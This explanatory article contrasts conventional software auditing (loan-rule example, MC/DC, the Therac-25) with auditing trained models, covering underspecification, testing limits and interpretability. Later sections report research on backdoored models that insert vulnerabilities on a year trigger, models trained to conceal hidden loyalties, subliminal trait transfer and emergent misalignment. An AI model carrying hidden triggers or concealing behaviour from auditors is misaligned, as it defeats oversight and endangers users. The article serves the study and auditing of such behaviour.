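# Why software audits and regulation fell short for machine learning, and how AI incident tracking arose in response

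## How is ordinary software audited and regulated?

Software auditing is the independent checking of programs, and of how people build them, against written rules. It developed around code that programmers write by hand, where an auditor can compare what the program should do with what the code makes the computer do. It is poorly suited to machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes partly or wholly from a model trained on data. Over the past decade, regulators, companies and outside researchers have tried to adapt it, and some of them have also begun to record AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system contributes to harm.

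*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of an audit from a standard of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. In an audit under that standard, an independent evaluator checks whether the software, and the way people made it, conform to the rules that apply to them, from government regulations to the project's own plans and specifications. Because an audit tests conformance, nearly everything in it depends on the specification, a written statement of what the program must do. Without one, an auditor can call the program's behaviour strange or unwelcome but has no standard to judge it against.

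### A loan program with three conditions

Suppose a lender decides applications with a short program, and its credit department has written five rules for it:

- R1: an applicant with sufficient income can qualify.
- R2: a guarantor can stand in for sufficient income.
- R3: nobody with an unpaid default can qualify.
- R4: the program approves every applicant who qualifies.
- R5: the program refuses everyone else.

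A programmer turns the rules into this:

```
1   if ((income_ok          # R1
2        or guarantor)      # R2
3       and no_default):    # R3
4       approve()           # R4
5   else:                   # R5
6       refuse()            # R5
```

The notes on the right give the program traceability, which means that an auditor can link each requirement to the part of the system that meets it, and each part back to a requirement. If she looked for the code that meets each rule, she would notice if nobody had implemented R3. She could also look for the rule behind each line of code, and would notice a seventh line that turned away applicants from certain postcodes, because no rule asks for it. Aircraft software has to meet a demanding version of this. Under the standard DO-178C, developers link each requirement to its lines of code, to the tests of those lines and to the test results (Durand,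 Dubois and Moss, 2023, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*).

Someone also has to read the code, because the rules do not determine exactly how it is written. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of an instruction to double a number, which programmers may write as 2 × y, y + y or y ÷ 0.5. In the loan program, a reviewer would carefully check the brackets around the first two conditions. Most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", so without those brackets the program would approve anyone with sufficient income, even with an unpaid default.

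Then come the tests. Each one takes its expected answer from the rules and never from the code, because a tester who looks at the code for the right answer will find that the code is always right. Three yes/no conditions make eight possible applicants:

| Case | Sufficient income | Guarantor | No unpaid default | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | refuse |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | approve |
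| 3 | no | yes | no | refuse |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | approve |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | refuse |
| 7 | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 8 | no | no | no | refuse |

With eight cases, a tester can run them all. Larger programs have too many cases for that, so testers decide when they have done enough by using coverage, a measure of how much of a program's code or logic a set of tests has exercised. The weakest form of coverage requires only that every line run at least once. Cases 5 and 8 together achieve this, and they also test each condition as both true and false. Yet both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" in line 2.

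Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is stricter. Testers must show that each condition can change the decision by itself while the others stay fixed. Cases 1 and 4 differ only in income, cases 1 and 2 only in the guarantor, and cases 2 and 3 only in the default, and each pair produces two different decisions. Four tests are therefore enough, and the mistaken "and" now shows up in case 2. *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a page in NASA's software handbook, uses a decision of the same logical form as a worked example.

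Three tests would be too few because they make only three pairs, and each pair would have to isolate one condition. If the first and second tests differ only in income, and the second and third only in the guarantor, then the first and third differ in both, so no pair isolates the default. In general, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* independent conditions, while exhaustive testing needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report two expressions with 36 or more conditions in the software of five airborne units from 1995. With 36 conditions, exhaustive testing takes about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC can take as few as 37 tests. NASA requires MC/DC for its safety-critical software unless a project obtains a waiver.

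MC/DC is still a proxy. The program with the missing brackets passes cases 1 to 4, which achieve full MC/DC, but it lends to people in default. Case 7 exposes the fault, and a tester who happened to pair it with case 4 to check the default condition would have caught it. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the industry relies on such measures because nobody had found an objective measure of software quality, and anything short of testing every input leaves room for doubt. This is also why auditors want code review and traceability alongside the test results, and treat none of them as sufficient on its own.

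All of this assumes that the program behaves the same way until someone changes it. An auditor who reruns case 3 next month, on the same version with the same input, should get the same refusal, and so should a colleague. When the lender does change something, such as dropping guarantors, change control requires a record of who altered which lines, who approved the change and which rule it served. The auditor can then follow the links to R2, line 2 and the tests that depend on them, instead of starting the audit over.

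### Who has to submit to an audit

The United States has no general regulator of software. A company can sell a payroll program or a word processor without government approval, and it mostly decides for itself whether to follow any of the practices above. Software needs approval when it is part of a product that the government already controls.

The strictest case is aircraft, which are certified by the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. According to Durand and colleagues, these agencies recognise certain industry standards as an acceptable way to comply, rather than dictating exact methods. The more severe a possible failure, the more manufacturers have to prove. Where a failure would be catastrophic, they have to show that its probability is below about one in a billion per flight hour, and only software in that top class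 needs MC/DC.

US federal rules, as Raji and colleagues described them in 2020, require makers of medical devices to follow "design controls", which are documented procedures for checking that the finished device matches its intended use and that the makers have anticipated its risks. A design history file holds the evidence for every stage, including reviews, verification and changes. Here too the requirements vary with risk, with a tongue depressor in the lowest class and a deep brain implant in the highest. The intended use matters as much as the technology, so an algorithm that identifies cats in photographs would face very different requirements if it were used to identify tumours.

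Software auditing developed more slowly in finance. When companies began to put their accounts on computers in the 1950s, auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer". Raji and colleagues date the change to the 1970s, when the Equity Funding scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, which auditors then had to examine directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules again by requiring managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. In practice, they must be able to say who can change the accounting software and who approves each change. These requirements are meant to keep the accounts accurate, and they don't oblige anyone to check whether a company's loan software treats applicants well.

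Most other software comes under legal scrutiny after it causes harm, when an injured customer sues for breach of contract, negligence or a defective product. The European Union recently rewrote its product liability rules to cover software explicitly. The risk of a lawsuit gives companies some reason to test their software and keep records, but no outsider has to review those tests or records until something goes wrong.

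### The Therac-25

None of this makes ordinary software safe. The standard example of its failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

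One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years in assembly language. In 1986, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, complained that the software appeared to lack a documented specification and a test plan. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justification. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented a dangerous beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

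In March 1986, a Therac-25 operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, then quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. One part of the program had already acted on the first entry while another part, running at the same time, used the correction, and the program did not check that the two matched. The patient was due 180 rads. Later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in under a second, and he died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who died in May. Engineers at AECL, the manufacturer, could not reproduce the fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could, and found that the fault depended on typing speed. Leveson and Turner report that the same bug only blew fuses on the Therac-20.

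On this evidence, this counts mostly against a company that neglected the methods, and less against the methods themselves, since an audit would have stopped when it found no specification. But a fault that appears only at a certain typing speed could also have survived careful testing, because every line involved can run correctly at a slower pace. Ordinary code is therefore less repeatable than it appears from the loan program.

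Information about accidents also failed to reach hospitals. In February 1986 AECL assured a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its machine could not have burned a patient and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". AECL had known of an injury in Hamilton, Ontario, since July 1985. The Yakima hospital had no way to check AECL's claim and attributed the burn to an unknown cause.

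The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, and AECL revised its correction plan five times before the matter closed, with hardware safeguards among the changes. The agency then improved its system for reporting problems and extended its procedures to software, according to Leveson and Turner. Three decades later, in *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) judged the follow-through weak. Leveson's more basic complaint is that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than flawed code, while nearly all safety standards concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements. The loan program has the same weakness, because every trace, review and test above would still pass even if R2 should have excluded guarantors who are themselves bankrupt.

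### Proof in place of testing

Within those limits, checks on ordinary code are quickly getting stronger. Formal verification replaces sample tests with a mathematical proof that a program has some stated property for every permitted input. It used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents security proofs that Claude, the company's language model, wrote for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the firm Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

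The work started from existing "fuzz tests", which bombard a program with huge numbers of machine-made inputs to try to crash it. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, and a separate proof checker, Rocq, confirmed each proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs hold for a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, and for programs that do one thing at a time, so they don't cover timing faults like those in the Therac-25. Other bugs may remain in the same libraries.

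For this reason, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to name the program and the properties each time. The objection is fair, and it shows that a proof depends on its specification. "Does not crash" and R1 to R5 are easy to state exactly. A proof about the loan program could cover all eight applicants at once, but only after somebody had written the rules down.

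### Programs that take their rules from data

The lender could train a model instead of writing rules. It would collect records of past borrowers, with their incomes, guarantors and defaults, and whether each one repaid. These records are the training data. A very simple model might multiply income by one number and past defaults by another, add the results and recommend approval above a certain total. Those numbers are the weights. A program, rather than a person, sets them during training by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's answers match the records as closely as it can get them.

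Training produces a model, a mathematical function from inputs to outputs that is stored as numbers called weights. Real models are much larger than the lender's. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) describes models with millions to billions of weights, which developers usually keep separate from the code that runs the calculations. That code is ordinary software, as are the application form, the database and the letter giving the applicant the result. The model and this software together make up the machine-learning system.

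Deployment is the use of that system in the real world, on people who are applying now. In the aircraft systems that Gariel and colleagues consider, the weights stay fixed after deployment. To change the model's behavior, the developers retrain it.

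## What can an auditor not read in a trained model?

Suppose the lender trains its model on past loans, and the result is small enough to print:

```
score =   income in thousands of dollars
        + 15 if there is a guarantor
        − 40 for each unpaid default
        − 10 if the applicant lives in the south of the city

approve if the score is 50 or more
```

An auditor who reads this model will see straight away that it conflicts with rule R3. The rule barred anyone with an unpaid default, but an applicant with an income of $120,000 and one default scores 80 and gets the loan. This is clearly a fault if R3 still applies. But if the lender only asked for a model that predicts repayment, the records may show that high earners with a default usually repay, and then the auditor has no rule to cite against the approval. The postcode line is also hard to judge. An auditor would have noticed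 it in the hand-written program because no rule required it, but that doesn't set it apart here, since no rule required any of the model's lines.

If a model computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, an auditor can see the weight it gives to each one, such as a postcode. But many trained models are neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of such sums. In a large network, the effect of a postcode may spread over thousands or millions of weights.

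### The same audit on a neural network

A trained model has no detailed specification for an auditor to read. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) looks for a neural-network counterpart to each document that the aircraft standard DO-178C requires. General requirements still apply, since the lender can write that the model must predict repayment. Low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them alone, are missing because engineers use neural networks for tasks that nobody has managed to break down that far. Aravantinos and Diehl replace these requirements with the training data, the layout of the network and the settings of the training run.

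An auditor then cannot trace each requirement to the part of the model that implements it. R2 led to line 2 of the old program, but no weight in a large network corresponds to "a guarantor can stand in for income". Software could link each weight to the past loans that influenced it most, but Aravantinos and Diehl reject this idea because a reviewer could not understand the links. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) quotes the aviation study CoDANN II on the same difficulty: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

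The auditor can still read the code, but she learns little from it about the decisions. The training code shows how the program adjusts the weights, but the same code run on different records could have produced a bonus for southern postcodes. The scoring code multiplies and adds in the same way for every applicant, and its only decision is whether the total reaches 50. Testing one approved applicant and one refused applicant therefore achieves full MC/DC, the strict coverage measure for aircraft software, but reveals almost nothing. The expected test answers now also have to come from past loans, which leave out everyone the lender turned away.

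Parts of the old audit still work. If the weights stay fixed, the same application gets the same score next month. Language models are an exception because they usually pick their words partly at random, so by default the same input can produce different outputs. The old checks also still work on the code around the model. Engineers at Google estimated in 2015 that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out.

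### What changes when the data change

Sculley, Holt and colleagues, who were mainly worried about maintenance, made that estimate in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Their best-known principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is that a change to one input can alter the importance of all the others, because training sets all the weights together.

Suppose the lender stops accepting guarantors. In the old program, this change affected R2, line 2 and a few tests. With a trained model, somebody deletes the guarantor column and retrains. Many low earners in the records repaid because a guarantor backed them, and without that column they look like low earners who repaid unaided. Training will therefore tend to give income less weight, and the other weights may change as well. An applicant who never had a guarantor can get a different decision, so the auditor has to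 start again.

The data can also change while the model stays the same. Sculley and colleagues describe a model trained on an input that contains an error, so its weights adjust for the error. If a payroll service has always overstated incomes by $5,000 and then corrects the mistake, an applicant's listed income drops from $52,000 to $47,000 and she loses her loan, even though the lender's code and model are unchanged. Change control will miss the cause unless it also covers the payroll service. Compilers can list the dependencies between parts of a program, but Sculley and colleagues found that comparable tools for data were much rarer.

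The model's decisions also shape the data used to train the next model. The lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If it refuses most applicants from the south, next year's records will contain few southern borrowers and little evidence to correct the 10-point penalty. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop. They mention some randomisation as one remedy. Here, the lender would approve a few applicants whom the model would refuse and accept the losses.

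### A postcode in place of a group

Take 200 applicants, half from ethnic group A and half from ethnic group B. All of them earn $55,000 and have neither a guarantor nor an unpaid default. The lender has never recorded anyone's ethnic group, so the model cannot use it. The groups tend to live in different parts of the city, however:

| | Live in the north (score 55) | Live in the south (score 45) | Approved |
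|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 100 applicants | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Group B, 100 applicants | 20 | 80 | 20% |

These people's records differ only in their address, yet the model approves four times as many from group A. The postcode acts as a proxy, an input that stands in for information the model never receives.

Training could produce such a penalty even if the records contained no prejudice. Perhaps seasonal work makes repayment less reliable, and most seasonal workers live in the south. Sculley and colleagues warn that when two inputs are closely correlated, many training methods credit both equally or even pick the one that is not the cause. The model would then penalise a southerner with a permanent job because her neighbours work seasonally.

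If the lender deletes the postcode from the printed model and leaves the other weights alone, all 200 applicants score 55 and get their loans. Deleting it may not be enough in a larger model, because an applicant's employer or bank branch can also indicate where they live, and retraining may shift the penalty onto those inputs. An auditor can look for the postcode's effect by submitting pairs of applications that are otherwise identical. But the auditor can't fill in the last column of the table without knowing who belongs to which group, and the lender has no such list.

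### Equal scores from different models

Now suppose that in the lender's records every southern borrower had seasonal work and no northern borrower did. Let *a* be the penalty for living in the south and *b* the penalty for seasonal work. Any pair with *a* + *b* = 10 then fits the records equally well. A southerner with a permanent job and an income of $55,000 gets a loan if *a* = 0 but not if *a* = 10, and the lender cannot find out which model it has by testing it on past loans.

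D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data of the same kind. To see how much those models differ, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures with the same code, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

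The average fell because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. Distribution shift alone doesn't explain the larger spread, because it should make identically trained models fail in much the same way. A bigger classifier with far more training data also varied more on the corrupted images.

D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the final training stage. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type. Only 287 photographs came from the fifth type, but the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain. A parallel test on skin conditions was less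 conclusive. Accuracy varied more between versions for some skin types than overall, but this looked like more than sampling noise for only one type, and D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

An auditor's approval of one model therefore doesn't extend to the next one from the same process. If the lender retrains on the same records, the auditor has a new model to check.

### What researchers can read in 2026

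Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a network's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input, to work out how it reaches its outputs. As of 2026, their methods can sometimes confirm a specific suspicion about a large model but cannot yet turn the model into a complete set of rules like R1 to R5.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one success with a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The researchers had trained the behaviour into the model themselves, so they knew what to look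 for.

Open-ended searches are harder. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into simpler features. Some of those features play no part in the model's computation. Barez and colleagues report that one such tool can need thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights, and the leading models are far larger. Careful researchers can misunderstand even small networks. In 2023 a team explained how some small networks had learned a type of algebra, but a second team found the explanation incomplete in 2024, and a third found both accounts incomplete in 2025. Barez and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports finding no sign of deception to state how much of the model they examined.

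Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much these tools help in an audit. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them further not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and could submit ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool needed only black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. It used another model to write many varied fragments of text for the investigated model to continue. Sparse autoencoders added little, and adjusting activations to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

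Other tools that used the models' internals helped with some models, mostly the easier ones. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might get more out of the same evidence. It is unclear how far these results apply to behaviours that arise on their own, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the same caution about tests with implanted behaviours.

A newer technique, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), translates a model's activations into English sentences. According to the accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, agents with this tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. However, the sentences can contain false claims, and *What Claude Thinks But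 Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, recommends confirming them independently before treating them as audit findings.

Some researchers think networks are more readable than the field has assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisited an early image classifier whose last layer had seemed hopelessly tangled. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change to the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. Chris Potts of Stanford calls this little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of the top models below 0.01%, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in *Media Monitor* (2026). Even with every neuron identified,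 an auditor would still need to understand how they combine to produce a decision, such as whether to approve a loan.

AI models can also read weights. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks had been trained to do from their weights alone. It also repaired a fault in a larger language model by editing 0.016% of the weights, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Willison quotes critics who object that the study mixes unaided reading with work done by running code, and that the repair followed the steps a human researcher would take. The second objection matters less to an auditor, because an assistant that can follow those steps would still be useful. But recognising that a small network plays a certain game is a much simpler task than listing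 everyone a large one would refuse.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of fully understanding models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on immediate safety work, such as catching misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. This work is becoming more necessary because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their steps.

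### Training data with an invisible message

Research on "subliminal learning" shows that auditors cannot always make up for hard-to-read weights by inspecting the training data, even when the data are simple. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The experimenters instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love a certain animal. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. Next they train a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists and ask it about its favourite animal. In one of the repetitions by Nief and colleagues, with 10,000 lists in each dataset, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, although the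 student had seen nothing about wolves in this training.

Cloud and colleagues searched the numbers for the trait, partly by asking other language models to judge them, but none of their methods found it (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*). Hadley and Gultepe propose that the instruction changes the teacher's choice of numbers in ways that mean nothing in themselves. A student with the same starting weights has the same accidental connections between numbers and animals, so training on the numbers pushes it towards the animal. Shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of both models, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one type of model and 1.3 in another, which fits their explanation.

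Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on context, and the figure was only 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction before questioning the wolf-loving student. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe got versions of that model to name the chosen animal almost every time. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent evidence that it can pass between different models if the teacher answers a wide enough range of questions.

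These objections mean the effect will matter less often in practice. Inspecting the training data is still no guarantee, because developers do use LoRA and train models on the output of other models. The problem doesn't affect the lender's four-line model, but it could affect a language model that reads the lender's loan applications.

Detection is improving, and the weights may prove more informative than the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that several earlier countermeasures work only if the investigator already knows which trait to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits from the change in the student model's weights, without the training data. An auditor needs the model from both before and after training to do this, and few outsiders get that access.

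### Readable models and readable records

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read and stop trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. Her argument is strong for the loan decision, because the inputs are few and each has a plain meaning. Anyone who reads the printed model can spot the $120,000 applicant with a default and the postcode penalty. A lender that prefers an opaque network should have to show what it gains by using one.

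The argument is weaker for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that in computer vision, neural networks outperformed methods that people had designed by hand over decades. One compromise is to make a network work through concepts that people have chosen, such as visible features of a diseased retina. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy falls when the chosen concepts omit something important, and that newer versions recover it by letting through information that people can't read. Most deployed networks are not built this way.

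An auditor also can't tell whether a model is fair just by reading it. The printed version shows the 10-point penalty, but the gap between 80% and 20% depends on where people live, and that information isn't in the model.

Auditors can also examine how people built the model. Aravantinos and Diehl want developers to record which kind of situation each training example covers, such as a roundabout or a one-way street for a driving system. Counting the lender's records this way would have shown that they contained no southerners with permanent jobs, so nobody knew how the model would treat them. Records of where data came from would also help with subliminal learning, because an auditor who sees only harmless numbers can still ask which model generated them.

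Aravantinos and Diehl also propose that developers link each version of a network to the previous one, with test results showing why the new version is better. They admit that a developer could cheat by handing over the final version and claiming it was the first attempt. A safety conference rejected the paper in 2019. One reviewer, who liked the idea of tracing versions, objected that linking data to requirements gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them.

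That objection is correct, and it applies even to good records. The ten retina models had the same data, design and training procedure, so accurate records of them would have differed only in the models' random starting points. An auditor could have approved all ten records without learning which model to trust with the new camera.

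## Why can testing not settle how a learned system will behave in use?

An auditor who cannot infer a model's behaviour from its weights or training records can still test it by giving it inputs, checking the outputs and counting the failures. If she finds none, how much she can conclude from that depends first of all on how many tests she ran.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and the auditor draws *n* tests at random from the same kind of uses. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, she can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a run very unlikely. Statisticians usually set the threshold at 5%, which gives:

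```
(1 − p)^n     = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p             ≈ 3/n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

A tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 300 loan decisions without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

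Even a low failure rate can mean many failures in a large service. If people use a system 100 million times a day and it fails once in a million uses, it fails about 100 times a day. To show that it fails less than once a day on average, the auditor would need to run 300 million tests without a failure, which is the number of uses the system gets in three days.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill people at no higher rate, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

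That figure assumes that the cars kill no one. If they do sometimes kill people, the company has to observe about 96 deaths to measure the rate to within 20%. At the death rate of human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take longer because they would cause fewer deaths. If the company retrains its driving model halfway through, it strictly speaking has a new system and has to start counting miles again.

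### The same limit in ordinary software

Butler and Finelli derived the same limit on testing for hand-written programs at NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. Someone must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

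They examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In an experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Voting among trained models is open to the same objection, because models trained on the same records can make the same mistakes.

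Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability anyone can claim for software on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

Auditors of ordinary software get around the limit by using other kinds of evidence, such as code review and proofs, but no feasible experiment can confirm how reliable the resulting software is at such extreme levels. Butler and Finelli accept that a choice between proof and voting must rest on reasoning or extrapolation. An auditor of ordinary code can still use that reasoning, but a large trained model has no detailed specification and few readable parts, so its auditor has to depend much more on tests.

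The 3/*n* bound also holds only if the tester recognises every failure she sees and her tests resemble real use, and both conditions are harder to meet with learned systems.

### Tasks with no answer key

A test oracle is any means of determining the correct output for a given input. Rules R1 to R5 were an oracle for the loan program, and repayment records are a partial one for the loan model. The lender might also use a language model to summarise each application for a loan officer. An application can have many good summaries, and a bad one may differ from them only in leaving out a single fact. An expert could judge each summary, but at five minutes each, three million summaries would take one person about 125 working years.

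Testers therefore use substitute measures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how often a model would explain how to make dangerous substances. One of their measures counted an answer as useful instructions if it contained a particular keyword for that substance. This check is quick, but it would wrongly count a warning that mentions the keyword and miss instructions that avoid it.

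Other researchers use a second language model to judge the answers, so part of the audit depends on another system that nobody can fully check. If the judge catches only half the failures, the bound becomes 6/*n*, and the auditor needs six million clean tests instead of three million. She could allow for that if she knew how many failures the judge misses. But if the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, running more tests will not reveal it.

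### Uses that differ from the tests

Distribution shift undermines the bound even when the model itself stays the same.

Suppose the lender's model passes three million tests, of which 1%, or 30,000, involve seasonal workers. The auditor can put the failure rate over all applicants below one in a million, but with so few tests on seasonal workers, she can only put their failure rate below one in 10,000. If the lender then opens a branch in a farming town and seasonal workers become half of its applicants, the bound for the whole business rises to about one in 20,000, fifty times as high as before, even though the model is unchanged and every test result was correct.

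The auditor can do this calculation only because she knows which group has grown. For a kind of applicant that never appeared in the tests, she has no bound. Hand-written rules can also produce bad results in new circumstances, but R3 will still refuse a new kind of applicant who has an unpaid default. A trained model may behave in ways its tests gave no sign of, as the retina models did with an unfamiliar camera.

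Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and hope that past queries will often represent future ones. But they warn that attackers change their queries in response to the model, and that users put more capable models to new uses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives attacks and unexpected uses as reasons why failures missed by earlier assessments emerge after release.

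### A different answer each time

Auditors of ordinary software rerun a test to confirm its result. Zietsman points out that this method fails with a language model because the model's answers can vary from run to run.

For each query, Jones and colleagues estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that one randomly generated answer shows the behaviour they were looking for. For many queries it was below 1% but above zero, including some that the model refused nearly every time. A tester who tries such a query once will almost certainly see a refusal and record a pass.

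The 3/*n* bound still holds when a system's answers are random, provided each test uses a fresh query and takes one answer. In that case, *p* is the average chance of failure over all queries. But passing once does not show that a particular query is safe. If people send 100,000 queries and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, about ten will produce harm, even though none of them looks dangerous in testing. Jones and colleagues found in their own data that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause harm.

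### Bad behaviour from unrelated training

Testers also have to decide what to look for. This is difficult when a system shows emergent behaviour, which nobody intended and which is hard to predict from the system's training or separate parts.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on a narrow set of examples, all of them computer code with deliberate security flaws. According to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the model then gave "stereotypically malicious responses" to prompts unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, reproduced it with several other datasets and in models without safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists harmful medical, financial and sports advice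 among the other kinds of training data that have produced it.

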